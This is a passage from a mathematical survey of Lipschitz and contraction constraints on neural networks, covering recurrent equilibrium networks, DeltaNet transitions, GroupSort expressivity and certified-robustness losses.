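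The formula also makes the network less flexible. With positive weights and a nondecreasing activation, raising one state can never lower another at the next step, so no unit can inhibit another. Bounding the sum of absolute values, as Gouk and colleagues do when they rescale weights for the maximum norm, gives the same guarantee while allowing negative weights.

### Gershgorin discs

Gershgorin's theorem also covers matrices with negative entries. Each row i defines a disc in the complex plane, centred at the diagonal entry Wᵢᵢ, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc. To see why, let x be an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, and let xᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of Wx = μx gives (μ − Wᵢᵢ)xᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, and dividing by xᵢ shows that |μ − Wᵢᵢ| is at most the radius.

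To put all the discs in the same place, Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues take a matrix M with zeros on the diagonal and entries between 0 and 1 elsewhere. They divide row i by its sum sᵢ, multiply it by a chosen radius r and add a chosen centre λ on the diagonal:

W = diag(r/s₁, …, r/sₙ) M + λI.

All eigenvalues then lie within r of λ. The absolute values in each row sum to |λ| + r, and for real λ this sum is below 1 exactly when the disc lies inside the unit circle. Keeping the disc there therefore also gives contraction in the maximum norm.

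This constraint still doesn't guarantee contraction in Euclidean distance. With λ = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the rows can be close to (0.1, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.1). Every row sum is 0.9, but the first column has length about 1.136, so the spectral norm is greater than 1.

### Experiments with the two formulas

Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues generated 828 untrained networks with two states, varying the weight formula, eigenvalue range, activation, depth and biases, and plotted how some of them behaved. These plots can't show the gap between the two norms for Gershgorin weights. In a 2 × 2 matrix, each row of M has only one nonzero entry, and dividing by the row sum turns it into 1. The formula therefore gives the matrix with rows (λ, r) and (r, λ) whatever M is, which leaves nothing to train. This matrix is symmetric, so its spectral norm equals |λ| + r.

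One of the plots shows a four-layer sigmoid network with a large unstable region, although its Gershgorin weights have eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The plot can't be right, because the absolute row sums are at most 1 and the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the network is strongly contractive everywhere. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues, however, give the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

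They make the opposite mistake with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, by listing its Lipschitz constant as at most 1. They judge an activation σ by the ratio (σ(z) − σ(0))/z, which compares z only with zero. For GELU this ratio stays below 1, but the slope reaches about 1.13. Contraction has to hold for every pair of states, so with GELU the row sums need to stay below about 0.88.

Skomski and colleagues trained models on data from three systems and searched at least 500 configurations for each. The errors are mean squared errors over a long simulation from a single starting state:

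| System | Best structured or constrained model | Unstructured, unconstrained model | Weights in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 0.00171 | 0.00496 | Ordinary |
| Two water tanks | 0.00050 | 0.00542 | Ordinary |
| Aerodynamic body | 0.00153 | 0.00484 | Reflections, singular values 0.4 to 0.7 |

The constrained models were clearly more accurate, but eigenvalue bounds can't explain why, because none of the best models used Perron–Frobenius weights. Two of the three had no weight constraints. Their advantage came from other choices, such as separate blocks for the state and the input, and penalties on predictions outside a plausible range. For the aerodynamic body, the error was about as large without the weight constraint as it was without any constraints. That is some evidence for bounding singular values, though the dataset had only 501 measurements, a third of which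 were used for training.

A contractive model also can't fit every system, because it has exactly one fixed point and so can't settle into a cycle or have two resting states. Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest letting the bound depend on the state. In a two-state example, they made the map expand within 20 of the origin, roughly preserve lengths from there to 40, and contract beyond that. The runs stayed bounded and settled into periodic motion.

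### A stable matrix in an unstable network

Skomski and colleagues noticed that the state-transition weights in their best models always had eigenvalues inside the unit circle. They suggested that composing such stable maps makes the whole model stable, and left the proof to future work. In general, this is false, even for a single layer with ReLU. Take

x_{t+1} = ReLU(Wx_t + b), where W has rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1), and b = (0, −100).

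The eigenvalues of W are complex, with absolute value √0.5, or about 0.71, so without the ReLU all runs would converge quickly. With the ReLU, if a run starts at (p, 0) with p positive and below 100, the second unit receives p − 100, which is negative, so it stays off and the next state is (1.5p, 0).

The gap between two runs that start at (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, from 0.1 to about 13 after 12 steps. By then the first coordinate has passed 100, the second unit switches on, and both runs spiral in towards (200, 50). But a run that starts at (0, 0) stays there. The network has two fixed points, so by Banach's theorem it isn't contractive in any norm.

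W is stable only because the second unit inhibits the first through the weight −2. When ReLU switches the second unit off, this feedback disappears and the first unit's activation is multiplied by 1.5 at each step. Bounding the spectral norm, for example by clamping the singular values in the USVᵀ form, would have excluded this matrix, whose norm is about 2.87.

Matrices without negative entries can't fail in this way. If W is nonnegative and the activation has slopes between −1 and 1, the absolute differences between two runs satisfy |Δ_{t+1}| ≤ W|Δ_t| in every coordinate, so |Δ_t| ≤ Wᵗ|Δ₀|. This bound goes to zero whenever the spectral radius of W is below 1, even if some row sums exceed 1. The eigenvalue bound is therefore enough for a single recurrent layer with Perron–Frobenius weights. For signed weights, the same argument works with |W|, the matrix of absolute values of the entries.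 In the example, |W| has a spectral radius of about 2.69.

### Contraction in a weighted norm

Requiring a spectral norm below 1 guarantees that a ReLU network is contractive, but it also excludes many contractive networks. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay and Manchester, 2019) gives the example of a ReLU layer whose matrix A has rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8). Its spectral norm is 1.44, but if we measure the difference Δ between two states by √(Δ₁² + 10Δ₂²), each step shrinks that distance to at most 97.4% of its previous value.

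We can measure the squared size of a difference Δ by V(Δ) = ΔᵀPΔ, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. A linear map A is contractive in this norm if P − AᵀPA is positive definite, meaning that zᵀ(P − AᵀPA)z > 0 for every nonzero z. Such a P exists if and only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. When P = I, the condition is that the spectral norm of A is below 1.

With an activation after A, the same condition still works if P is diagonal. V is then a weighted sum of squares, and an activation with slopes between −1 and 1 can't increase any of them. If P has off-diagonal entries, the condition is not enough in general, because shrinking one coordinate can increase V. This explains the failed example. That W has spectral radius below 1, so some P satisfies the condition, but no diagonal P does, because the top-left entry of WᵀPW is 2.25p₁ + p₂, which always exceeds p₁.

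Revay and Manchester tested the weighted norm by predicting the joint angles of a person's left leg from the movements of the other limbs, a task that could help to control a prosthetic leg. Their networks had a lower error than networks with spectral norms below 1 for nearly all participants and training runs, and for all of them when the networks had three layers. Some unconstrained networks became unstable and gave unbounded errors. Part of the advantage may come from a better starting point for training, which Revay and Manchester introduced in the same paper.

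### Turning the inequality into free parameters

The condition on P and A is awkward to enforce during training because it multiplies the unknowns together. The set of stable matrices is also not convex. Manchester and colleagues give two matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each has spectral radius 0.5, but their average has spectral radius 1.25.

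The solution is to write the linear system in a redundant form, Ex_{t+1} = Fx_t, so that A = E⁻¹F. Consider the block matrix

H, with rows (E + Eᵀ − P, −F) and (−Fᵀ, P).

If H is positive definite, then multiplying it on both sides by the stacked vector (Δ_{t+1}, Δ_t) gives

2Δ_{t+1}ᵀ(EΔ_{t+1} − FΔ_t) − V(Δ_{t+1}) + V(Δ_t) > 0.

The bracket is zero because the system satisfies EΔ_{t+1} = FΔ_t, so V has to fall at every step. H contains no products of unknowns, which makes it possible to work backwards. Start with any matrix X, and set H = XᵀX + εI for a small positive ε. This is positive definite because zᵀHz = ‖Xz‖² + ε‖z‖². Then read off

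P = H₂₂, F = −H₁₂ and E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + S),

where S is any skew-symmetric matrix. Every X gives a stable system, and every stable linear system has a representation of this kind.

With a single state, the blocks are numbers and the formula becomes a = −2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂). Since H is positive definite, |h₁₂| < √(h₁₁h₂₂) ≤ (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2, so a lies between −1 and 1.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

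Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend this to nonlinear models. Leaving out inputs and biases, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the form

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bw_t, w_t = σ(v_t), v_t = Cx_t + Dw_t.

The activations w_t appear on both sides, so they can depend on one another within a time step. If D is strictly lower triangular, each activation depends only on earlier entries of w_t, and the program computes them in order. This acyclic version includes ordinary deep networks, whose layers are stacked in w.

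For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the differences between two runs satisfy Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit. The proof for the SLL layer used the same fact. Multiply each inequality by a positive weight λᵢ and add them up. The network is contracting if, for all nonzero differences,

V(Δx_{t+1}) − V(Δx_t) + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0,

because the sum is never negative, so V must fall. The weights λᵢ deal with the activations, so P no longer has to be diagonal.

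In the redundant form, H gains a third row and column of blocks for w. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, and write B̃ = EB, C̃ = ΛC and D̃ = ΛD. The new entries are −B̃, −C̃ and, in the corner, 2Λ − D̃ − D̃ᵀ. Training again adjusts a free matrix X, and the program reads the blocks from XᵀX + εI. In the acyclic version, half the diagonal of the corner block gives Λ, and the negated entries below the diagonal give D̃. The program then inverts E and Λ to recover A, B, C and D. With n states and q activations, X has (2n + q)² entries, or 90,000 for n = 75 and q = 150.

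The construction guarantees a contraction rate below 1, but the rate may be very close to 1. A small change to H enforces a chosen rate. Revay and colleagues apply their rate α to V, which is a squared distance, so α = 0.81 means distances shrink to 90% of their previous value at each step. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, states the condition for distances directly and uses the trained P to compress a finished network. Projecting the states orthogonally, with angles measured by P, onto any smaller subspace preserves the contraction rate, and the choice of subspace affects only the accuracy.

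A contracting network can still be very sensitive to its inputs. To limit this, Revay and colleagues replace the zero on the right-hand side of the inequality with γ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ, where Δu and Δy are the differences in input and output. Summing this inequality over time for two runs that start in the same state shows that the whole output sequence changes by at most γ times the change in the input sequence. They give a free parametrisation for this condition too.

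### Monotone equilibrium networks

When D isn't triangular, the program has to solve w = σ(Dw + b), which may have several solutions or none. For a single ReLU unit with D = 2 and b = −1, both w = 0 and w = 1 are solutions. Making the right-hand side a contraction guarantees a unique solution, but a weaker condition is enough, namely that 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ is positive definite for some positive diagonal Λ. If two different solutions existed, their difference Δw would satisfy ΔwᵀΛ(D − I)Δw ≥ 0 by the slope inequality, but this condition makes that expression negative.

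For a single unit, the condition is D < 1, so D = −5 is allowed. The equation w = ReLU(−5w + b) then has exactly one solution, which is b/6 when b is positive. Repeatedly substituting w into the right-hand side doesn't converge to it, so programs use other methods, such as Peaceman–Rachford splitting. Winston and Kolter's monotone equilibrium networks rely on the condition with Λ = I, and setting D = I − ½(XᵀX + εI + Y − Yᵀ) satisfies it for any X and Y. In a contracting REN, the condition holds automatically because it concerns the corner block of H.

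A unique solution doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant. Manchester and colleagues report that on the handwritten digits of MNIST, equilibrium networks with a Lipschitz bound had an error of about 15% under adversarial perturbations of size 5, while the other networks in the comparison, including Winston and Kolter's, had errors of 50–60%. The bound also slightly reduced the error on clean images.

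### How well the guaranteed models fit data

Revay and colleagues trained acyclic RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet, in which a device on the wing shakes the aircraft and three sensors record the response. They then searched for the input changes that affected the output most. The error is relative to the size of the measured signal:

| Guaranteed sensitivity limit γ | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
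|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| Contracting, no chosen limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tight limits are nearly exact. For γ = 10, the true Lipschitz constant must lie between 8.8 and 10, a much narrower range than product bounds usually give. But networks trained under these limits have almost twice the error of the network that is only required to contract.

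Requiring only contraction seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all here. The contracting REN was slightly more accurate than an LSTM with about as many parameters, and it was about a tenth as sensitive as a plain recurrent network. An earlier contracting design without the matrix D had an error of 24%. Letting the activations depend on one another in cycles didn't help, since the full RENs had errors between 16.8% and 30.3%.

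Some models are designed to forget their starting state. An observer, for example, estimates a system's hidden state from a few measurements, usually without knowing where the system started. If a contracting observer predicts the next state correctly whenever its current estimate is correct, then the true sequence of states is one of its possible trajectories. Contraction makes all its trajectories converge, so its estimates approach the true states from any initial estimate.

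Revay and colleagues trained a REN to estimate the state of a simulated reaction in which heat spreads along a line, with one sensor in the middle. The estimate started at 0 and the true state at 1, and the error quickly fell to nearly zero. A copy of the simulation that also started at 0 never caught up with the true state.

If the observer's one-step predictions are off by at most ρ, its eventual error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α) times a factor that depends on P, where α is the contraction rate for distances. For ρ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and a factor of 2, the bound is 0.4. The guarantee requires the prediction error to be at most ρ for all states, but training measures that error only on a sample.

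### Linear recurrences

Many recent sequence models avoid the problem of activations by leaving them out of the recurrence. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) discusses one family, selective state-space models, which are inspired by the models used in control. In a linear recurrence, the memory follows h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + c_t, where A_t and c_t can depend on the current input. The nonlinear functions act between layers instead of between time steps.

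If each A_t is diagonal, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and its singular values are their absolute values, so bounding the eigenvalues also bounds the spectral norm. For example, keeping every diagonal entry between −0.99 and 0.99 makes each step contractive in Euclidean distance, even if the entries change at every step. Without the diagonal form, eigenvalue bounds ensure stability only for a fixed matrix, as the earlier example of a matrix alternating with its transpose showed.

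The model DeltaNet uses a transition that isn't diagonal but is still safe. Its memory is a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a key k of length 1, a value v and a writing strength β, and updates

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

Multiplying the update by k gives S_t k = (1 − β)S_{t−1}k + βv. With β = 1, the new value v replaces whatever the memory held for key k, and with β = 0 nothing changes.

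When k has unit length, the matrix I − βkkᵀ has eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction of k and 1 in all perpendicular directions. The matrix is symmetric, so its singular values are the absolute values of these eigenvalues. For any β between 0 and 2, its spectral norm is therefore 1 (in two or more dimensions), and no sequence of keys can amplify a difference between two memories. Without normalisation, the eigenvalue in the direction of k would be 1 − β‖k‖², which is −3 for a key of length 2 and β = 1.

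### Negative eigenvalues and state tracking

If β stays between 0 and 1, no eigenvalue is negative, which rules out some simple computations. Suppose a model must output whether its input so far contains an odd or even number of ones. On a long run of ones, the transition and the added term are the same at every step, so each component of the memory along an eigenvector follows s_{t+1} = as_t + c. Each change in s is a times the previous one. If a is between 0 and 1, s keeps moving in the same direction, towards a limit or, for a = 1, at a constant rate. The correct answer alternates at every step, so the output would have to depend on ever smaller relative differences in s. With a = −1 and c = 0, the sign of s flips at every step and gives the answer directly.

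Grazzi and colleagues proposed letting β range up to 2 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). At β = 2, the transition I − 2kkᵀ is a Householder reflection. With k = (1, −1)/√2, it swaps two coordinates of the memory, so the model can track objects that change places. With β = 1, the same key replaces both coordinates with their average, which erases the difference between them.

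A single factor I − βkkᵀ is symmetric, so it can't cycle the positions of three objects in one step, which would take two swaps. The later design DeltaProduct multiplies several such factors for each token, which allows rotations. Every factor has spectral norm at most 1, so the product does too. The wider range therefore adds new abilities, and differences in memory still never grow.

Strict contraction works against this kind of memory. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the transition by a decay factor α below 1, which lets the model clear old content. For ordinary language modelling, forgetting seems to matter more than perfect retention. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) reports that plain DeltaNet did significantly worse than Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, and attributes this to the missing decay.

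The usual definition of Gated DeltaNet does not include the extended range. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) defines α and β as lying strictly between 0 and 1, so all eigenvalues are positive and each transition is strictly contractive. It also describes normalising keys and queries as crucial to performance.

These recurrences also rarely make up a whole network. The 16-layer research model in *SpectralShift* (2026) has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, which compares all pairs of tokens directly. The bound on the transitions doesn't cover the attention layers. Within a Gated DeltaNet layer, it covers only how differences in memory evolve when the inputs are the same. A change in the input also changes k, v, α and β, so the bound gives no Lipschitz constant for the layer.

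## What the constraints cost in expressivity

Every constraint described so far excludes some functions. A network can fail to fit a target because the Lipschitz bound excludes it, as a bound of 1 excludes 2x. Multiplying the output by L allows functions up to L times as steep. A network can also fail to fit a target that satisfies the bound. If its layers can't represent the target, a different activation or layer can widen the range of functions it represents. If they can represent it but training doesn't find suitable weights, only a better loss, optimiser or starting point helps.

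### Bounding each layer excludes more than bounding the network

Networks with one hidden layer and an overall Lipschitz constant of at most L can approximate every L-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves this for ReLU and some other activations. A construction in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) makes the result plausible. For any finite set of data points, there is a piecewise linear function that passes through all of them and is no steeper than the steepest line between two of the points. This function consists of maxima and minima of linear functions, which a sufficiently deep ReLU network can compute.

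So a bound on the whole network excludes only the functions it is meant to exclude. But computing a finished network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so most methods bound each layer instead, which is a stronger requirement. For example, the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 1-Lipschitz but has a product bound of 2.

### A ReLU network with full slope everywhere is linear

Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with a single output and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 at almost every input, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The result holds for activations that work entry by entry, never decrease and have slope at most 1.

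The proof starts at the output. Write the network as f(x) = wᵀσ(z) + b, where z holds the inputs to the last hidden units and w the final weights, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is the transposed Jacobian of z applied to the vector with entries wᵢσ′(zᵢ). That Jacobian has norm at most 1, so the gradient can have length 1 only if

Σ wᵢ²σ′(zᵢ)² = 1.

Since Σ wᵢ² is at most 1, the sum Σ wᵢ²(1 − σ′(zᵢ)²) is at most 0. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit with a nonzero weight therefore has slope ±1, which must be 1 because σ never decreases. This holds at almost every input, so these units only add a constant. The last two weight matrices then merge into one, whose norm is still at most 1, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Repeating it leaves a single linear layer.

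The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and it isn't linear, so no ReLU network of this kind computes it. With one hidden layer, the network is Σ uᵢ·ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ), where the vectors u and w have length at most 1. Far to the right, only units with positive wᵢ are active, and far to the left, only those with negative wᵢ. The slope on the right minus the slope on the left is Σ uᵢ|wᵢ|, which is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For |x| this difference is 2, so the closest symmetric result is |x|/2.

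The theorem rules out an exact match but not an approximation, which improves slowly with depth. If each hidden layer has two units, the input line becomes a path in the plane. A ReLU sets one coordinate to zero for points on its negative side. With well-chosen weights, this turns the left half of the line by a small angle δ and shrinks it by a factor of cos δ, while a large bias keeps the other unit active. With δ = 180°/n, n layers fold the left half onto the right half. On a bounded interval, the output then has slope 1 on the right and −cosⁿ(180°/n) on the left, which is −0.61 for 10 layers and −0.95 for 100.

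Under the maximum norm, the constraint is that the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix add up to at most 1. Anil and colleagues report that Huster, Chiang and Chadha proved in 2018 that ReLU networks with this constraint can't approximate |x|, however many layers they have.

Anil and colleagues also measured the loss of expressivity in higher dimensions. They chose pairs of distributions with a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, for which the ideal 1-Lipschitz function is a cone of slope 1. In 128 dimensions, a ReLU network reached 0.51 of that distance with three layers and 0.60 with seven. In 512 dimensions, the figures were 0.46 and 0.49.

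The same tension appears in ordinary classifiers, even though they don't need a slope of 1 everywhere. When Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the largest stretch they observed in the ReLU networks was closer to 8. With tighter limits, up to about 10% of the ReLU units were on for every training image, so those units acted linearly on the training data.

### GroupSort and MaxMin

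Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and maps each pair (x, y) to (max(x, y), min(x, y)). This is the same operation as the OPLU activation in the recurrent networks above. At almost every input, MaxMin's Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal, so backpropagating through it preserves the gradient's norm. The linearity theorem doesn't apply because MaxMin doesn't act on each entry separately.

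MaxMin can be used to compute |x| exactly. Multiplying x by the unit vector (1, −1)/√2 gives two entries, which MaxMin sorts into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The inner product of this result with the same unit vector is |x|.

The absolute value can produce MaxMin in turn, since max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2. An orthogonal matrix forms the sum and difference of x and y, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and multiplying by the same matrix again gives the maximum and minimum. The two activations can therefore represent the same functions under spectral norm limits. Anil and colleagues describe such a layer as folding space along a plane.

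Larger groups don't let a network represent any more functions, because stacked MaxMin layers with permutation matrices can carry out bubble sort. Larger groups do reduce the depth a network needs. A three-layer network that sorts all its units at once scored 1.00 on every cone, while MaxMin scored 0.87 in 128 dimensions and 0.72 in 512. With seven layers, MaxMin rose to 0.95 and 0.88. But Anil and colleagues found that sorting all the units at once often made training harder.

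### The lattice argument and its norms

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The proof uses a *lattice*, a set of functions that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Suppose all members are 1-Lipschitz on a closed, bounded region, and that for any two points in the region and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member takes those values at those points. Then the lattice contains functions arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function on the region.

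To get within ε of g, we fix a point x and, for every other point y, take a member that agrees with g at both x and y. By continuity, this member stays above g − ε near y. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding members stays above g − ε everywhere and equals g at x. By continuity, this maximum also stays below g + ε near x. Repeating this for each x gives neighbourhoods that cover the region. Finitely many of them are enough, so the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within ε of g everywhere.

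Linear functions can take any two permitted values, so the remaining step is to build maxima and minima. This can be done by running two networks side by side, applying MaxMin to their outputs and keeping one of the results. But both networks read the same input, so their first matrices are stacked, and the stacked matrix can exceed a spectral norm limit of 1. For example, two stacked copies of a row of length 1 have spectral norm √2.

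Anil and colleagues avoid this by using different limits. For Euclidean input distances, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. Both limits still hold after stacking. The theorem covers input distances in every p-norm, but Neumayer and colleagues object that this can be misleading, because every matrix after the first still needs the row-sum (maximum-norm) limit, which designers rarely use.

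Anil and colleagues left the question open for spectral norm limits and reported no function that their networks had failed to fit in experiments. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, then proved that MaxMin networks under these limits can't exactly represent a certain zigzag function of one variable. The function equals x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½. Its average slope over [−x, x] approaches 1 as x grows, and they show that networks built from absolute values can't combine this with a decreasing middle segment. The proof covers every activation with only two linear pieces.

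Approximating the function on a bounded interval is less demanding than matching it exactly on the whole line, and with enough depth even a ReLU network can do it as closely as desired. The small turns that approximate |x| work here too, if successive layers alternate between the two corners. With n turns at each corner, the middle slope is −1 and the outer slopes are cosⁿ(180°/n), which approaches 1 as n grows. Prach and Lampert say that a close approximation on a bounded interval seems impossible, but their evidence comes from three-layer networks 40 units wide.

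For the spectral norm, a general approximation theorem exists only with a looser Lipschitz bound. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proves that networks with weight matrices of spectral norm 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output if a final step may multiply the result by up to √2. This raises the guaranteed Lipschitz constant from 1 to √2, which shrinks certified radii by 29%.

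### Activations that training can shape

Another option is to train the activation itself. Neumayer and colleagues study linear splines (chains of straight segments) with trainable corners and slopes no steeper than 1. They prove that networks using splines with three segments can approximate anything that networks with other 1-Lipschitz, entry-by-entry activations can represent under the same weight limits. This is because any 1-Lipschitz linear spline is a composition of splines with at most three segments each, and identity matrices can link them.

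Under spectral norm limits, networks with spline activations are at least as expressive as GroupSort networks, because splines can represent the absolute value function. Under maximum-norm limits, GroupSort networks are at least as expressive as spline networks. Whether spline networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function remains open.

General spline activations are hard to train. According to Prach and Lampert, one earlier design needed three learning rates and extra loss terms. Their N-activation fixes the slopes at 1, −1 and 1 and learns only the positions of the two corners. They prove that networks two units wide with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable. In certified image classification, the N-activation was only competitive with MaxMin, which suggests that the functions MaxMin cannot represent are not the main obstacle there.

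In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an activation that feeds each number into several functions whose squared slopes add up to 1, such as sine and cosine, or ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The activation then never shrinks a small difference in the forward pass. Gradients can still shrink in the backward pass because the output has more entries than the input. With the ReLU pair, for instance, one hidden layer can represent |x|/√2, compared with |x|/2 for plain ReLU, but still not |x|.

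Networks that use sine and cosine were trained to compress and reconstruct images of digits, under a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a learned measure of distance. Their training error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. Seven other constrained designs, including MaxMin, did about as well as the linear method or worse. MaxMin networks can represent many nonlinear maps, so their result looks more like a failure of training than of representation, although the comparison used only one random seed. On digit classification, the sine and cosine networks had the lowest training loss at seven of ten Lipschitz limits, but all methods had nearly the same test accuracy.

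### Residual networks with ReLU

ReLU does much better in a residual layer, because the layer also passes its input on directly. For example, the convex potential layer x − 2Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx) with the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2 computes MaxMin, because it swaps the two entries of x if the second is larger and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. Their first theorem lets both width and depth grow. The network's first linear map computes all the linear pieces of the target, and later layers combine them through maxima and minima. Each row of the first map has length at most 1, but the spectral norm of the whole map can be much larger. For example, it is near 10 for 100 similar rows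 of length 1. The network as a whole is still 1-Lipschitz, but no constraint on the individual layers guarantees this during training. The theorem doesn't cover existing implementations, which cap the norm of the first map at 1.

A second theorem solves the problem by using a new design whose width is only the input dimension plus three. The network carries a copy of the input and computes one linear piece at a time. The three extra entries hold the running minimum, the next piece and the largest minimum so far. Limits on each block of rows in the linear maps between residual layers together make the whole network 1-Lipschitz, even though some of the maps are not 1-Lipschitz by themselves.

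### What remains unproved for several outputs

The theorems above mainly concern a single output, but most classifiers have one score per class. Maxima and minima work on each output separately, but ten outputs that are each 1-Lipschitz don't necessarily make a 1-Lipschitz vector. If all ten are the same function, the vector can change √10 (about 3.2) times as much as each entry.

This problem disappears when the maximum norm is used for both inputs and outputs, because the size of a change in a vector is then the largest change in any one entry. Anil and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to several outputs in that norm. For Euclidean distance, Murari and colleagues show that residual networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. They leave approximation by 1-Lipschitz networks to future work, and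 Neumayer and colleagues call the extension to several outputs highly non-trivial.

### Whether a 1-Lipschitz classifier can be accurate

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that representational limits may prevent Lipschitz methods from achieving high performance and handling harder problems. A common, stronger version of this objection is that a small Lipschitz constant makes accurate classification impossible.

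Requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz does not in itself restrict which predictions it can make. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) point out that if a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them. They agree that the constraint reduces expressivity for regression, where the size of the output matters.

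Even with a limit on each layer's norm, a ReLU network can still represent every decision boundary it could without the limit, because the rescaling of weights and biases described under orthogonality penalties brings every norm to at most 1 without changing the predicted classes. The constraint does reduce the margin, since all the scores shrink.

For two classes, the best function for certification is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value at any input is the distance to the nearest change of class. Béthune and colleagues prove that no equally accurate classifier has larger certificates than the signed distance to the ideal boundary. The signed distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a plain ReLU network with spectral norm limits can match it exactly only if the boundary is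 flat.

### How the loss sets the trade-off

Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss function. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−τyf(x))), where f(x) is the network's score and the temperature τ is 1 by default. An unconstrained network can bring this loss close to zero by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. If two images of different classes are 1 apart, the best scores of equal magnitude are 0.5 and −0.5. At τ = 1 these give a loss of 0.47, not far below the 0.69 that results from assigning both classes equal probability.

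The temperature τ determines how much more weight training gives to misclassified examples than to correct ones. An image on the wrong side of the decision boundary by 0.5 gets e^(0.5τ) times the gradient weight of one on the right side by 0.5, which is 1.6 times for τ = 1 and about 22,000 times for τ = 20. At a low temperature, training therefore leaves some errors uncorrected in exchange for wider margins on the majority. In a demonstration by Béthune and colleagues, a classifier trained at low temperature treated a small cluster with 10% of the data as noise, while one trained at high temperature fitted it.

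As the loss's temperature τ approaches zero, training depends only on the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of the inputs even when the classes don't overlap. They also say that as τ grows, the classifier gets closer to the highest possible accuracy on the training data, while certified radii tend to shrink. Raising τ has the same effect on the loss as raising the Lipschitz limit by the same factor, so knowing that the limit is 1 is little help in predicting a classifier's accuracy unless τ is also known.

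This addresses the claim about boundaries but doesn't make certified training easy. Prach and Lampert observe that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. The two findings are compatible because fitting labels is much easier than fitting them with a wide margin.

### How close classes limit certified accuracy

Suppose a classifier correctly labels two images of different classes that are a distance D apart. Its prediction has to change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the two certified radii can add up to at most D. Two images of different classes that are closer than 2ε therefore can't both be certified at radius ε. If 1,000 of 10,000 test images form 500 such pairs, certified robust accuracy can't exceed 95%, whatever the architecture.

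If all images of class A are at least D from all images of class B, there is no such conflict. Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest image of class A, and define d(x, B) in the same way. The function

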